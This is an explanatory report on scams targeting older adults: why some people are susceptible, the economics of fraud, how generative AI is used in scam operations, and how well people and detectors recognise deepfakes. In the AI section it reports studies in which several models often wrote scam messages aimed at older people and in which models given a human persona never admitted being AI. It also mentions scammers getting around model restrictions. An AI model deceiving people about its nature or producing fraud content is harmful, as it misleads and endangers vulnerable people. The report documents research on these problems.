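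Brain scans in the same research also showed that older adults had a weaker response than younger adults to untrustworthy faces in the anterior insula, a region associated with gut feelings. A 2022 study, *Age-Related Differences in Amygdala Activation Associated With Face Trustworthiness*, also found an age difference in ratings of faces that looked ambiguously untrustworthy.

These ratings are limited evidence about fraud. They record first impressions, and a person whose face looks untrustworthy may be honest. Many victims also never see the scammer. The finding applies poorly to celebrity deepfakes too. People who make fake endorsements choose faces that the public already trusts, and Castle and colleagues found little difference between older and younger adults' ratings of trustworthy faces.

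In experiments called trust games, one player decides how much money to invest with another, who may keep the proceeds. Older adults have been more likely than younger adults to invest with partners who had an untrustworthy reputation, but the evidence is inconsistent, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *Age Related Changes in Interpersonal Trust Behavior* (2019).

In *The Connection Between Deception Detection and Financial Exploitation*, older and younger adults judged emotional pleas, some from murderers who were lying, and decided how much to donate. Older adults were more inclined to believe the pleas, and people who were more inclined to believe gave the liars more. Yet both age groups gave the liars about $31, so something else must have made the older participants more careful or the younger ones more generous. General trust also did not distinguish the people who complied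 with the fake agency in Chicago from those who didn't, or victims from non-victims in the Canadian survey.

### Excitement and anger

Scammers often try to excite people about a prize or frighten them with the threat of arrest, because strong emotion can distract people from signs of deception. *Emotional Arousal May Increase Susceptibility to Fraud in Older and Younger Adults* (Kircanski, Notthoff and colleagues, 2017) tested this with 116 people aged 65 to 85 and 115 aged 30 to 40.

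The participants played a computer game in which they had to press a key quickly to win money or avoid losing it. The researchers secretly rigged some of the rounds. One group lost a relatively large amount, such as $5, at the start of each block of rounds and then gradually won money to the sound of applause and cash registers. A second group won first and then gradually lost money to the sound of boos and buzzers. The third group played for little or no money, without sounds, to keep them calm.

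After each of the eight blocks, participants saw an advertisement that the FTC had judged misleading, such as one for a car product that supposedly saved a lot of fuel. They rated how much they believed the advertisement and how likely they would be to buy the product, both on a seven-point scale.

Excitement and anger both made people more interested in buying, though neither made the advertisements seem more believable. A customer who doubts a claim may therefore still buy if the seller has made them excited or angry. The effect of these emotions did not differ significantly between the age groups.

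Older adults reported a stronger intention to buy than younger adults in all three conditions. The age difference was no longer statistically significant after controlling for vocabulary, short-term memory and processing speed, so cognitive differences may explain some of it. However, the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a remaining effect of age.

The published paper directly tested whether the effects differed between older and younger adults and did not find a difference. Stanford News' earlier article on the research, *Financial fraud targeting older adults often involves appeals to emotions*, had suggested that only older people were affected, quoting a researcher who said that younger adults, examined separately, did not show the same effects. But a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another do not prove that the groups differ.

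The main result also covers only the roughly 60% of participants whose mood changed as intended, or who stayed calm in the calm condition. They may differ from the rest in other ways, which weakens the benefit of random assignment. Saying one would buy a fuel-saving gadget if cost were no object is also much easier than paying for it. The study supports the advice to wait until one is calm before making a financial decision, but gives no reason to aim that advice only at older adults.

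### Loneliness, depression and bereavement

Loneliness is a plausible cause because many scams offer company. Daniel rang Ruth most days for five weeks and asked about her grandchildren. Someone with few visitors may value such calls, and has fewer people who might notice something is wrong. Alberts and colleagues report that several studies have linked loneliness to susceptibility to scams.

In the Chicago experiment, however, loneliness scores were almost identical for those who complied, those who were sceptical and those who never engaged. But one call about a government file is a poor test of whether loneliness makes people easier to defraud. It may matter much more in a romance or investment scam, where the scammer spends weeks befriending the victim.

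The evidence on depression is somewhat more consistent. *Psychosocial characteristics of victims of special fraud among Japanese older adults* summarises two analyses of the Health and Retirement Study. In the larger, with about 31,000 participants, fraud victims were more depressed and had less education than others. In the smaller, with 4,661 participants over 50, victims were also more depressed, but they were younger and had more education. It is less certain whether depression makes people easier to defraud, since losing one's savings can also cause depression.

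Bereavement could increase the risk of fraud. A widow may take over investments that her husband had managed, receive a life insurance payment and lose the person who would have told her not to answer the phone. Studies that measure loneliness or depression don't isolate these changes. Comparing married and widowed people wouldn't isolate them either, because the widowed group would include people who lost a spouse twenty years ago and may be neither lonely nor inexperienced with money. Researchers would need to follow people through the months before and after a death.

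### Exposure

*Consumer Fraud against Older Adults in Digital Society* (2023) found that older people were less likely to be victims of consumer fraud overall, because they used the internet and shopped online less, which gave scammers fewer chances to reach them. Among people who used the internet and shopped online equally often, the older ones were more likely to be victims.

This helps reconcile the two sides of the dispute. Ross and colleagues studied how many older people become victims, while the phishing experiments measured how people respond once a scam reaches them. A group can have few victims even if its members are highly susceptible. If this is true of older people, they will lose some of their protection as they spend more time online, even if their judgement doesn't change.

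Online shopping is also a risk among older people. *What is a capable guardian to older fraud victims?* describes telephone interviews with 2,000 people over 60 in Arizona and Florida. Those who shopped remotely or had low self-control were more likely both to encounter a fraud and to fall for one. Greater age also predicted becoming a victim. Men and people with more education encountered more attempts, but neither trait appeared among the predictors of falling for one.

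For investment fraud, differences in how often fraudsters target people may explain the whole age difference. The FINRA Foundation, which is attached to the self-regulator of US brokerage firms, found that fraudsters targeted older people more often, but that older people were no more likely to be victims once the analysis accounted for targeting. But an earlier survey by the foundation, from 2013 and cited in DeLiema (2018), found that older Americans were both more likely to be targeted and more likely to lose money when targeted. That survey asked about many kinds of potentially fraudulent offer, so both findings may be right for the frauds they cover.

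Researchers can also conclude that frequent scam attempts caused a person's first loss when the attempts were partly a result of it. Someone who replies to one scam may end up on a list that other scammers buy, and will then report many more attempts.

### Averages, a vulnerable minority and the size of the loss

Two groups can have the same average vulnerability even if one includes people at much greater risk. Suppose, for illustration, that every younger adult has a 6% chance of falling for a certain scam, while 90% of older adults have a 4% chance and the other 10% have a 24% chance. The average for older adults is also 6% (0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 24). A survey comparing these averages would show no effect of age, although a tenth of the older group would account for 40% of that group's victims.

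Many studies probably miss that tenth. Kircanski and colleagues screened out people with signs of cognitive impairment, and Alberts and colleagues recruited older people who take part in studies online. Burnes and colleagues say their estimate applies to cognitively intact people and is probably too low. Studies that include frailer people, or look for differences among older adults, tend to find a more vulnerable group. In the 2024 phishing study, that group was older carriers of APOE4 with weak working memory. A national poll of people aged 50 to 80 found an especially strong link between poor health and vulnerability to scams, according to the Massachusetts Healthy Aging Collaborative's *National Poll on Healthy Aging Examines Experiences with Scams Among Older Adults* (2023).

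People who are vulnerable to fraud are not easy to identify by age alone. In the Chicago experiment, those who complied were 86.2 years old on average, and the sceptics were 85.8. A bank that delayed every large payment by customers over 80 would inconvenience many who were in no danger and would not protect a vulnerable 68-year-old.

Larger losses don't prove greater vulnerability either. If Daniel deceives Ruth and a 22-year-old student equally well, each might send him $250. But when he later asks for $18,000, only Ruth has it, so she can lose far more. AARP attributes at least part of the rise in losses with age to older people having more money to lose. A scammer also has more reason to spend five weeks on someone with a house and a pension than on someone with an overdraft.

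Much of the rise in older adults' reported losses between 2020 and 2024 came from victims who lost very large sums, often $100,000 or more, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says*. Scammers could have produced much of that rise by finding wealthier victims or keeping them engaged for longer, without older people becoming any easier to fool. Losing the same sum also does more harm to a retired victim, who may have no salary to replace it.

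## What does generative AI change for the scammer?

Generative AI makes it far cheaper to write to strangers and keep them talking, in almost any language. In small experiments, AI systems have persuaded people about as well as human writers, or better. But the large scam operations that researchers and AI companies have observed still rely on people to run the conversations and ask for the biggest payments.

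### The cost of a conversation

A scammer's profit is the number of people contacted, times the share who pay, times the average loss, minus the cost of contacting people and talking to those who respond. Sending a million emails costs very little, but answering the replies is expensive because someone must respond to each one, sometimes for weeks, and most of the people who reply will never pay.

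In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012), a researcher at Microsoft, argues that so many scam emails tell a crude story because it saves the scammer time. In one online catalogue of these emails, 51% mentioned Nigeria, a country that many people already associated with scams. Sceptical people delete such an email at once, so the scammer corresponds only with the few who are likely to send money. A more believable email would find more victims, but it would also attract many people who drop out after long correspondence. This is a theory rather than a finding from scammers' accounts, and some scammers may copy an email that worked for somebody else.

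Suppose a scammer can send either a crude email or a believable one to a million people, and each victim loses $2,000. All the numbers here are invented:

| | Crude email | Believable email |
|---|---|---|
| People who reply | 100 | 5,000 |
| People who pay | 10 | 30 |
| Money taken | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| Profit if a conversation costs $20 | $18,000 | −$40,000 |
| Profit if a conversation costs 20 cents | $19,980 | $59,000 |

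When a conversation costs $20 in human labour, the scammer earns more by sending the crude email. Once a conversation costs less than about $8, the scammer earns more with the believable email and defrauds three times as many people. The example generously assumes that software gets people to pay as often as a person would. But even if the software passed the 300 most promising people to a human at $20 each, the scammer would still earn $53,000 from the believable email.

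Herley's general rule is that pursuing everyone in a group pays only if

d > C / (G + C)

where d is the share of the group who would pay, C is the cost of pursuing one person, and G is the scammer's gain from a victim after that cost. G + C is therefore simply what the victim hands over. At $20 a conversation, a scammer who takes $900 from each victim (older adults' median reported loss in 2024) needs one person in 45 to pay. At 20 cents, one in 4,500 is enough. Cheap conversation therefore makes it worthwhile to pursue people who are unlikely to fall for the scam, and people who have little to lose.

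Generative AI also helps scammers who start with little money, by lowering the cost of each attempt. In one of Herley's examples, an attempt costs $20 and one target in a thousand pays. A scammer with $10,000 can afford 500 attempts and has about a 60% chance of running out of money before finding a victim. At 20 cents an attempt, $10,000 would pay for 50,000 attempts, and the scammer would almost certainly find dozens of victims.

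### AI-written emails

*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) tested AI-written phishing emails on 108 older volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. Each person received one to three emails, 268 in all. Twelve people, or 11%, clicked on a link, which took them to a page explaining the study. One of them, an 85-year-old retired physician, told the researchers he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank had declined the payment.

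| AI that wrote the email | Emails sent | Clicks | Share clicked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 91 | 8 | 8.8% |
| Grok | 83 | 3 | 3.6% |
| Claude | 22 | 1 | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek | 40 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT | 33 | 0 | 0% |

(The published counts by model add up to 269 emails, one more than the stated total.)

The table doesn't reliably show which AI writes the most dangerous emails. GPT's result is based on only 33 emails, so its true rate could be as high as about 10%. The emails also differed in content. One of Meta's offered a free coffee at a charity event, and people may click on that more readily than on a warning about their benefits, whichever model writes it.

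The 11% is a share of people, most of whom received more than one email, and the rate per email was 4.5%. Nobody lost money, and someone who clicks for a free coffee may well stop when a website asks for a card number. The volunteers also knew they were in a study about emails. Heiding and Lermen think this made them more careful, though it could also have made some of them more willing to open an unfamiliar message.

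The study had no human-written emails for comparison, so it can't show that AI made the older volunteers more likely to click. An earlier trial compared the two, but mostly with people at universities. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, divided 101 people into four groups. A generic phishing email got 12% of recipients to click. An email by human experts got 54%, as did emails that an AI tool wrote after searching the web for information about each recipient. When a person checked and corrected the AI's work, the rate was 56%. With about 25 people in each group, the last three results are effectively the same.

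The AI tool used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which AI companies have since replaced with more capable models. Even with those older models, an email cost about four cents, while researching and writing one by hand took the researchers about 34 minutes. They estimated that a phisher in a low-wage country would earn $95 an hour with AI and lose $2 an hour writing expert emails without it. Building the tool would cost about $16,000, so the phisher would need to target roughly 10,000 people to break even. These estimates assume that 2.35% of people who click go on to lose money, a rate taken from legitimate marketing.

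The comparison is unfair to the human experts. The estimate assumes they spend half an hour on each recipient, but in the trial they wrote one email and sent it to their whole group of about 25. Spreading the half hour over 25 people would turn the loss of $2 an hour into a profit of about $80, not far below the AI's $95. Heiding and colleagues reply, in effect, that a single email would not suit a larger and more varied group, which is probably true. Their estimate also leaves out the time it takes to turn a click into a payment, and Herley's whole argument depends on that time.

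### Long conversations

In romance-baiting, a scammer befriends or courts the victim for weeks, then steers them into a fake investment, usually in cryptocurrency. Many of the people who write the messages are trafficking victims whom crime groups force to work in guarded scam compounds in Southeast Asia. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Most had been low-level scammers, and the rest included managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

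The researchers mapped one division of about 300 people in Myanmar. Some 87% of its staff followed scripts to find targets and win their trust, then had to hand the victims over to senior staff, who extracted the money. A language model could plausibly do much of the scripted work, but the 87% comes from a single division and is the share of staff who do that work, not the share of the work that AI has replaced.

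The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 insiders they interviewed from then on reported using ChatGPT daily. Workers pasted in a victim's messages and copied out a suggested reply. They also used ChatGPT to translate and to make rough drafts sound like an upper-class professional. They used face-swapping software for brief video calls. A minority of the insiders described trials in which one worker used AI to answer several victims at once. These 34 people are not a random sample of scam workers, but since all of them reported daily use, AI use is probably not rare in the compounds.

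None of the insiders described an operation that had automated the whole scam. The main obstacle was that trafficked workers still cost less than automated access to an AI model. Herley assumes that conversation is expensive, but the compounds had already made it cheap through coercion. One insider said that managers even charged workers for "breathing seaside air". AI may therefore save more for a scammer who pays ordinary wages or works alone. The comparison will change as AI prices fall or as police raids make the compounds more expensive to run.

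Gressel and colleagues also tested whether an AI could win someone's trust. For seven days, 22 people messaged two partners on WhatsApp, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. They thought both partners were human, but one was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of participants (roughly ten people) and the human persuaded 18% (roughly four). Participants also reported more trust in the AI and sent it most of their messages. One said the AI "made me feel heard and understood".

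The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, so the trial does not show that AI can beat professional scammers. The staff also recommended a puzzle app, while the AI recommended a productivity app, which more people may have wanted anyway. Another ten people dropped out before the end. The participants had agreed to keep chatting, whereas a real target can ignore a stranger's first message, and installing a free app is a much smaller step than investing one's savings. The researchers did not report separate results for older people. Still, the trial suggests that a long, friendly conversation probably doesn't require a human.

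### What AI companies see

AI companies can see some of this work because scammers use their products. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes an operation that probably ran from Cambodia and targeted young men in Indonesia. It bought social media advertisements for a fake dating service. The advertisements led to a chatbot that played a flirtatious receptionist and then sent the men to Telegram. There, human workers used ChatGPT alongside automated replies, and a "mentor" pressed each man to pay for a series of "missions". The scammers also had ChatGPT write daily reports listing each victim's "kill" value, the final sum they hoped to take from him.

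OpenAI thinks the operation probably defrauded hundreds of people a month, but its evidence comes largely from what the scammers typed. The victims were not older adults, but the sequence of advertisement, chatbot and human adviser is close to Ruth's invented case.

A second operation in the same report targeted people who had already lost money to a scam. The scammers invented at least six law firms, promoted them through social media and online advertisements, and demanded fees to recover the lost money. The FBI has warned that this scheme particularly targets the elderly. The scammers used ChatGPT to produce a fake bar association card for one of the "lawyers", but mostly they used it to translate messages. With translation, a worker who speaks no English can now write to Americans in the style of a New York attorney.

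OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes another Cambodian network, which ran romance, investment, gambling and police-impersonation scams at the same time. Its members used ChatGPT for fake personas, translation, forged documents, and records of staff debts and disciplinary fines. They also used it to make advertisements for "chatter" jobs that included flights and meals. A network that had automated its conversations would have little reason to recruit people to chat. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) similarly says that an earlier Cambodian network tried to make its existing work more efficient and error-free.

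### Refusals and bans

AI developers try to prevent this by training models to refuse harmful requests and by looking for accounts that misuse the models. To test refusals, Heiding and Lermen sent six leading models 240 requests for scam messages, most of them explicitly aimed at older people. Several models often agreed. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 were the least willing. The results are for 2025 models, and developers may have changed how their models respond since then.

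Refusals work poorly when the request looks innocent. A scammer who asks a model to translate a message about how someone slept is making the same request a real boyfriend might make, and the message itself gives the model no reason to refuse. When Gressel and colleagues gave models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic a human persona and repeatedly asked whether they were AI, none disclosed that they were.

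There is better evidence that refusals hinder amateurs. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) studied discussions on cybercrime forums, with later data added up to July 2026. From late 2024, forum users complained that ways around the restrictions were harder to find and usually stopped working within a week. Many had earlier been excited about "dark" chatbots sold for crime, but the apparent makers of one admitted that a modified ChatGPT would do just as well. Some users turned to models they could download and run themselves, which no company can later restrict. They found these slower and much less capable, although that drawback will shrink as downloadable models improve.

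Monitoring an account can reveal signs of fraud that a single request does not. A translated love letter doesn't prove fraud by itself, but the same account may also contain a list of victims and their "kill" values. Some members of the February network gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice. OpenAI banned the accounts in all these cases and shared information about the July network with other companies and the authorities. But a banned user can try to open another account or switch to another company's model, and OpenAI says it increasingly sees offenders who use several models. OpenAI began its July investigation after a tip from WhatsApp, and its reports can't show how many scammers it misses.

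### Cloned voices

When a scammer phones pretending to be a grandchild in trouble, a cloned voice may persuade more people to pay, but it saves little work because the call lasts only minutes. The scammer also needs a recording of the grandchild's voice and the phone number of that grandchild's grandparent.

The FBI recorded just over $5 million in losses to these "distress" calls in 2025. Even if every victim was over 60, that would be less than 0.1% of older adults' reported losses. Many cases surely go unreported, but the figure also includes calls without a cloned voice. Scammers ran this fraud long before voice cloning existed, relying on crying and a bad phone line. Researchers would have to compare calls with and without cloning to find out how much it adds.

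Researching each target may also take less work. In the 2024 phishing trial, the AI tool found accurate and useful information about 88% of the participants, although they had already told the researchers where they worked or studied and in what field. According to HousingWire, scammers who fake emergencies over the phone now also pose as other relatives and close friends, which gives them more voices to choose from.

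### Does AI matter more than labour, data and payment channels?

Heiding and Lermen say that AI is "fundamentally transforming fraud economics". The best financial evidence for this comes from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. Scam operations with visible payments to AI vendors took in an average of $3.2 million, compared with $719,000 for the others, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses*. They also made 35.1 transfers a day, compared with 3.89 for the others, according to The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud*. That article argues that scam networks used to need staff for every conversation, which limited how many victims they could handle, and that AI has removed this limit.

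The figures don't show that AI caused the higher income, because a large, successful operation also has more money to spend on AI tools. The operations with links to AI vendors had nine times as many transfers but only 4.5 times the income, so each transfer brought in about half as much, assuming that both groups ran for similar periods. That would fit the prediction that cheaper conversation makes it worth pursuing victims who would pay less, but it would also fit victims paying the same total in more instalments.

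Hughes and colleagues are much more sceptical, having found that AI had caused little disruption on the forums they studied. It had made the most difference in work that was already heavily automated, such as search-engine spam and social media bots, and in some romance scams. But their study excludes organised crime groups, which run the compounds where every recent interviewee reported using ChatGPT.

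*All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) counted references to AI in about 373,000 posts and comments on fraud and hacking from Dread, a dark web forum. It found 1,102 mentions, a rate of 0.30%. Of these, 682 came from a section on hacking and only eight from the sections on exploiting banks and laundering money. Those two sections are small, but AI also came up in a smaller share of their content, about 0.05% compared with 1.04% in the hacking section. Posts about laundering drew the most replies, perhaps because making stolen money usable is difficult and every case is different.

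The count has an important gap because none of the sections is devoted to talking to victims, where language models seem most useful. The sections cover subjects such as stolen cards, forged documents and laundering. A scammer who uses ChatGPT to translate love letters also has no particular reason to mention it on Dread.

However convincing a chatbot is, scammers still need a way to receive the money and move it out of reach. Cryptocurrency was involved in $4.35 billion, or 56%, of the money that older adults reported losing in 2025, HousingWire reports. Complaints that mention AI account for only 4.5% of the losses, although victims are more likely to know how they paid than whether the scammer used AI. Scammers also use cryptocurrency to buy supplies, such as kits for sending fraudulent text messages, according to Fortune (2026).

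Good data on potential victims can partly make up for more expensive conversations. If each conversation costs $20 and each victim brings in $900, a scammer needs one person in 45 to pay to break even. A list of people who have already fallen for a scam might easily do better than that, so the scammer could profit without any AI. Recovery scams depend on finding people who have lost money before, and older adults reported losing $540 million to them in 2025, according to HousingWire.

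The evidence so far suggests that AI has made existing scam businesses more productive without replacing their workers, their data or their ways of moving money. This higher productivity could still mean many more victims. It also makes the remaining costs more important, particularly the cost of reaching people. OpenAI concluded that targeted advertisements were probably a key reason the fake dating service succeeded, and that AI-generated content alone did not seem decisive in any of the operations it described.

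Cheaper conversations can also make advertising affordable for scammers. Suppose one in every thousand people who click on an advertisement eventually pays $900, so a click is worth 90 cents on average. A scammer who spends $20 talking to each person who clicks would lose money even if the advertising were free. One who spends 20 cents can pay a platform up to 70 cents a click without losing money, and the advertiser of the fake benefits card in the earlier auction example paid 67 cents.

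## Can people or software recognise an AI-generated scam?

People are little better than chance at distinguishing AI-generated faces, video and text from real ones, and somewhat better with voices. Software is more accurate in the laboratory, but it makes many more mistakes on compressed phone calls and clips from social media. Even a perfect detector of fakes would miss many scams, such as those that use a real voice, and it would also flag honest businesses that use synthetic voices.

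### Cloned voices

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 Americans with a commercial service, ElevenLabs, that costs as little as $5 a month. They then tested 604 listeners. (Farid co-founded a company that develops detection techniques, as the paper's 2024 preprint discloses.)

About half of the listeners heard pairs of clips and said whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, they said yes about 80% of the time. The typical listener said yes to only 11% of the pairs of similar-sounding strangers, so they weren't agreeing with everything. The other half heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They recognised 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, where guessing would give 50%.

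The clips lasted about five seconds on average, and the listeners did not know the speakers. A grandmother who gets a call saying her grandson has been arrested knows his voice, which might help her notice a poor clone or make her quicker to believe a good one. She would also be worrying about him rather than listening for a fake, and Barrington and colleagues expect inattentive listeners to do worse.

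Listeners judged longer clips and unscripted speech more accurately. Barrington and colleagues therefore suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions. This seems risky for someone who is easily persuaded, because a longer conversation also gives the scammer more time. In the Chicago experiment with the fake government agency, about half of those who spoke to the agent went along with them.

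People may also be growing more suspicious of real voices. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, had 1,768 people play an online listening game and compared the results with a similar game from 2021. Players caught 71.2% of the fakes, hardly fewer than the 72.9% in 2021, but their accuracy on real recordings fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Some of that fall may come from the choice of recordings, since the newer game used collections published after 2021. The average for fakes also hides a weakness. Players caught only 61% of the clips from commercial voice generators, which are among the easiest for a scammer to use. (Müller also works for one of the companies that sell them, Resemble AI.)

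### Faces, video and text

*As good as chance*, a meta-analysis, pools the results of 56 papers with 86,155 participants:

| Material | Average accuracy | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | 62% | 38% to 83% |
| Video | 57% | 48% to 67% |
| Images | 53% | 42% to 65% |
| Text | 52% | 37% to 66% |

All four ranges include 50%, so the pooled results are compatible with guessing. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026), a newer meta-analysis of 36 studies, puts accuracy at 56.1%, slightly but reliably above chance.

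Poor detection of AI-written text probably does the least harm. Honest companies also use AI to write to their customers, so knowing that a language model wrote an email doesn't help a reader much in deciding whether to trust it. Claire's messages to Ruth, the widow in the invented case, would have been just as fraudulent if a person had typed them.

### Do older people do worse?

Older people are often worse than younger people at recognising AI-generated voices and faces, but the results for video are inconsistent. Barrington and colleagues found no significant effect of age, but their listeners averaged 35, so probably few were over 65. Müller and Choong found no trend with age either, but their age comparison stopped at 49.

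Herrmann and Cui (2025) found in *Impaired Prosodic Processing but Not Hearing Function* that adults aged roughly 55 to 79 mistook Google's computer voices for human ones more often than adults in their twenties and thirties did. Many people lose high-frequency hearing as they age, so Herrmann and Cui removed the sound above 4 kHz for some listeners, but the age gap remained. In a second experiment, people who were better at recognising emotion from tone of voice were also better at recognising AI speech, and older listeners were worse at both. Herrmann and Cui used ready-made voices rather than clones, and excluded people with hearing aids.

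*Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) tested how well 1,664 people aged 20 to 69 could detect AI-generated faces. They were right 85% of the time, far more often than in most studies, perhaps because the task was simple. A reanalysis of the data, *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), found that accuracy was 88.5% among people in their twenties but 65.9% among people in their sixties. Accuracy fell faster with age on phones (0.6 percentage points per year) than on computers (0.2 points). Small screens may hide telling details, but participants chose their own device, and few of the older ones used a computer.

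Older adults may find fake faces more convincing than real ones. In *When fakes feel real*, Washburn, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 147 people to rate how real faces looked on an 11-point scale. Younger adults rated the fakes 0.25 points higher than the real photographs, and adults aged 60 and over rated them 1.11 points higher. The researchers had removed fakes with obvious flaws, as a careful scammer would.

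*Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* found that the chance of spotting a fake video rose by 3.3 percentage points with each ten years of age, but this result is based on a single deepfake. Among the adults in *Deepfakes and scientific knowledge dissemination*, older people did worse than younger ones.

Hearing loss may make it harder to tell whether a video is real. In *What I See is What I Hear* (2026), deaf and hard-of-hearing participants were 76.4% accurate and hearing participants 88.0%, mainly because the deaf and hard-of-hearing group mistook more genuine clips for fakes. The study did not compare age groups.

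Confidence is also a poor guide to accuracy, at least with voices. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, studied people aged 30 or under and found that confident participants were more accurate with faces but not with voices. Older adults in *AI virtual digital human influencers vs. human influencers* were confident they could tell AI presenters from real ones in health videos, but had no consistent method and judged poorly.

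### How detectors work, and where they fail

Most detectors are programs that learn from large collections of real and fake material to recognise the faint patterns AI generators often leave. Other detectors look for things that generators get wrong, such as blinking, head movements, the match between lips and words, or the slight changes the pulse causes in a face. *Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites accuracies of 83% to 100% for pattern-based detectors on images and 80% to 90% on video. Detectors that examine faces and movement range from 50% to 96% and need high-quality footage.

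A detector scores each clip and flags those above a threshold set by its operator. Lowering the threshold catches more fakes but also flags more real clips.

A detector trained on fakes from only a few generators may learn to recognise those generators rather than fakes in general. In *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes*, detectors separated real from fake speech perfectly when the recordings resembled their training data. On unfamiliar recordings they did worse than guessing, because they often labelled real speech as fake.

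Detectors also score lower on videos from outside the laboratory. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) reports that one detector scored about 99% on standard test videos but about 80% on a collection of videos from the internet. A harder test, Deepfake-Eval-2024, uses deepfakes that people shared on social media in 2024, which are more like scammers' videos than laboratory collections are. On this test, freely available detectors lost roughly half their usual score and no commercial system reached 90% accuracy, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026).

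AI-generated voices are hard for software to detect on phone calls because networks compress speech, removing detail that listeners hardly miss but a detector may need. Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026), in *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, measured this effect using the equal error rate, which is the error rate when a detector's threshold is set so that the share of fakes it misses equals the share of real voices it wrongly flags. Compression raised one detector's equal error rate from 9.5% to 23.5%. A simpler version of the detector lost less accuracy but still had an equal error rate of 22.9% after compression.

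*Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) found that newer compression methods, which use AI, cause detectors to make more severe errors, including flagging real speech as fake. In *AUDDT* (2025), a detector called 82% of real recordings fake after software had enhanced the sound. A genuine caller whose phone filters out traffic noise might be flagged for the same reason. The same detector was right only 8.7% of the time on a set of replayed recordings.

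Independent tests on phone-quality sound are only beginning. The testing company Podonos has released versions of 4,524 clips that imitate calls on networks from landlines to 5G. No results for them had appeared by November 2026, according to *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a paper promoting a vendor's detector.

General-purpose chatbots can also examine pictures. Kim and colleagues gave 19 AI models the portraits that people had judged, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got 92.8% right, 27 percentage points more than people in their sixties. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 identified every fake but also called 22.7% of the real photographs AI-generated. Across all the models, about a quarter of the verdicts changed at least once when the researchers repeated the test with different example pictures. An older person might well do better by asking a good chatbot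 than by judging a picture alone. But many fake profiles use stolen photographs of real people, and a chatbot that correctly calls such a photograph real could reassure the victim.

### Rare scams and false alarms

A detector that seems accurate can still produce mostly false alarms if scams are rare. Suppose it catches 95% of scam calls and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and that one call in 10,000 is a scam. In a million calls, it would catch 95 of the 100 scams but also flag 9,999 of the 999,900 honest calls. That is about 105 false alarms for each scam caught.

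Someone who receives five calls a day would get a false alarm about every three weeks but a real scam call only about once in five and a half years, so they might have learned to ignore the alarm before a real scam call came.

The table compares this detector with one that makes 23.5% errors of both kinds, like the one tested on compressed speech. (The second row assumes that every scammer uses a fake voice and every honest caller a real one.) The last row shows the better detector applied only to a group of riskier calls, one in 100 of which is a scam:

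| Detector and calls | Scams per million calls | Scams caught | False alarms | False alarms per scam caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% caught, 1% false alarms, all calls | 100 | 95 | 9,999 | 105 |
| 76.5% caught, 23.5% false alarms, all calls | 100 | about 77 | about 235,000 | about 3,070 |
| 95% caught, 1% false alarms, riskier calls | 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 1 |

Choosing which calls to check helps a lot. A phone could check only calls from unknown numbers, or only calls that mention a payment. But it would miss scammers who fake a familiar number or avoid mentioning money.

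### Looking for the scam instead of the fake

Daniel, the man who took Ruth's savings, was human, so a voice detector would not have flagged him. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) argues more generally that even perfect recognition of synthetic media would not prevent deception.

Synthetic voices are also becoming common in phone calls. *FEND* (2026) examined 1,000 calls made by a commercial AI phone system and found that another AI had answered 69 of them. A detector that flagged every synthetic voice would flag many harmless calls.

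Software can instead analyse what the caller says. Daniel asked Ruth to keep the card a surprise, set a deadline and requested a transfer, which are warning signs whatever the voice sounds like. *Before the Warning Comes Too Late* (2026) describes a system that updates its estimate of the fraud risk during a call. It made useful predictions before calls ended, but the researchers did not measure how soon it reacted once the fraud began. A warning in the last minute could come after the victim had read out a password. Much of the testing used scripted conversations in synthetic speech, without the interruptions and noise of real calls. The researchers advise against blocking calls automatically, because the system will sometimes be wrong.

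Honest calls can contain the same warning signs as scam calls. A bank's real fraud department also calls unexpectedly, talks about suspicious payments and wants a quick answer. *TeleAntiFraud 2.0* (2026) therefore tests software on both scam calls and lawful calls about similar subjects, and is designed to add new scams in monthly editions. Long scams are even harder to detect. Daniel spent most of his calls asking about Ruth's grandchildren, so software that assessed each call separately might find nothing suspicious for five weeks.

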